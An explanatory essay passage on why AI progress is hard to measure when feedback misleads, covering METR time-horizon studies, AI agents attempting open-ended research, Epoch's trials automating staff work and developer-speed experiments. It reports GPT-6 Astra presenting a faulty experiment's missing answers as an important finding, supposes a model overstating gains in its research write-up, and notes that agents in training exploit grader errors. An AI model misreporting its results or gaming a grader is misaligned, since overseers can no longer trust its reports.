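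METR has tried to measure how well models do work where the feedback misleads. Its staff found none of the tests that models designed useful, but according to Newsroom America, they rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year before. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. A rating of "borderline" has no unit, so nobody can say how many months of progress it represents.

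Even on checkable tasks, time horizons measured in hours are hard to interpret. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that errors in the human times hardly changed the doubling time, but that an error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon of 27 hours could then be anywhere from 12 to 62.

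### Research without an answer key

Suppose a company asks an AI model to invent a better method for training other models, and the model overstates the gain when it writes up its experiments. If the company already has a strong method of its own, it can find the exaggeration by comparing the two. Otherwise, it has little except the write-up to judge by.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, graded research that has no answer key by giving an agent the central question from each of two unpublished papers and asking the papers' authors to review what it wrote. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and extra money for computing.

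The agents did all the engineering without help. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset complete papers. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed researchers beforehand, and most expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the authors rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' first hypotheses were the right ones, close to the authors' own, but the agents dropped them after small, weak tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals, found nothing and concluded that no signal of that kind could work, which its reviewer called "a huge leap". If a program learning chess by self-play gives up on an opening too soon, thousands more games can correct the mistake. These agents gave up with time left, and each had spent less than half of its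 money.

The agents did not cheat significantly, and their feedback was not misleading. They could send drafts to a copy of the model that acted as a strict reviewer. In about fifteen rounds, it never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the authors later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims until the paper was honest but no longer interesting. Both agents gave too much weight to a more favorable verdict from one outside reviewing tool.

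Two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers knew an AI had written them, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have disqualified them anyway. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and nearly every failure recurred.

### Epoch's own jobs

Research is an unusually hard test, but AI systems have also failed at ordinary office work. In February 2026, Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, gave AI systems some of his own tasks and counted a task as done only if he would want to use the result. The systems failed every task. One was to move an article from a shared document to Epoch's newsletter and website. According to Epoch AI, the system did part of this but handled the footnotes badly.

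In October, Epoch tried six models on 11 tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the items on the checklist Epoch would apply to an employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) write in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Epoch would have rejected or returned every one of these results if a person had submitted it. The items the models met may also have been mostly the easier ones. For example, models suggested promising research topics but were worse at turning them into runnable experiments.

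In a small experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on their text output so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models. A faulty experiment can still produce numbers that look like results, as this one did.

Epoch repeated the test in November with six newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on its index of general capability. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard for an employee.

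Epoch had meanwhile been testing models on Slay the Spire, a strategy video game in which players build a deck of cards while climbing a tower. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning more than 90% of their runs at the basic difficulty. The same newsletter reported that AI could not yet do the jobs of Epoch's staff.

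The comparison makes AI look a little further behind than it is, because Epoch removes tasks that the models have mastered. It dropped a simple chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step.

### Developers who thought they were faster

People who use AI also have to learn from results whether it helps. In a 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced developers completed 246 real tasks in large open-source projects they knew well, with AI tools randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

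These were skilled people judging their own daily work, but they had no way to check their judgments. A developer who finishes a task with AI never finds out how long the same task would have taken without it. Watching a program write code may also feel easier than writing it, and people can mistake less effort for less time. Einhorn and Hogarth's waiter had the same problem because he never saw what a customer would have tipped after different service.

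In February 2026, METR (2026) reported a second round of the trial, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though the margins of error for both groups included no change. METR put little weight on these figures because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks rather than risk having to do them without AI. The tasks on which AI helped most were therefore probably missing from the data, much as the low scorers were missing from the personnel manager's records. METR thinks it likely that AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but it could no longer tell from the experiment by how much.

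A company that asked its developers in early 2025 whether AI tools helped them might have paid for tools that slowed them down. One that banned the tools after reading about the slowdown might have kept the ban long after much better models were available. An owner who judged Andon's 15 companies by their profit after 77 hours would have chosen the agent that sold nothing.

### Can people repair the signal?

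People can change a score that rewards the wrong thing. The help line could count a problem as solved only if the customer doesn't call again within a week. Hanging up would then score very little. Reading out the script would still raise the score in some cases, because some customers would give up, so the gap between the score and the problems actually solved would shrink but not close.

A little arithmetic shows how much a better grader helps. Suppose that submissions vary in real quality with a standard deviation of Q, and that the grader makes independent errors with a standard deviation of E. If both follow the usual bell curve, then on average

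real advantage = advantage in score × Q² / (Q² + E²)

If Q and E are both 10 points, a submission that scores 20 points above average is truly only 10 points better than average. If developers halve the grader's errors, a submission with that score is 16 points better. The formula assumes that errors fall at random, but an agent in training will find the errors that favour it and repeat them.

If AI reviewers' verdicts are reliable, developers could train models on them, as they do with tests and proofs. The study by Kirgis and colleagues offers some evidence that they could be reliable enough, since the AI reviewers rejected both drafts and mostly gave sensible reasons. But both drafts deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have reached the same verdicts. Researchers would still have to show that the same reviewers accept strong papers.

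Human experts could give the feedback instead, but they are slow. Spending half an hour on each of the 44 million chess games that AlphaZero played against itself would have taken one reviewer about 11,000 working years. Experts are also inconsistent. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice sent some of its submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Expert review is therefore better suited to checking a trained model than to training one from scratch.

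Testing for longer would also help, since harm that a test misses often appears later. But it is expensive, because METR's method needs human times for comparison. Timing two specialists on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would take 3,200 hours, and the models would probably be obsolete before the results were ready. Researchers have also begun to check the tests themselves. In October, Mantell and Stewart reported that Epoch had reviewed eight benchmarks, verified one, found three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four.

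The best evidence that developers can narrow the gap comes from work that people judge directly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best score on the Remote Labor Index, which consists of freelance projects, rose more than sixfold between the index's release and the test of Claude Fable 5. The best score has risen further since. Models could not have achieved that by learning to pass software tests alone. But a client can judge an animation or a floor plan on the day it arrives, whereas the client may not learn that a program is hard to change until somebody has to change it.
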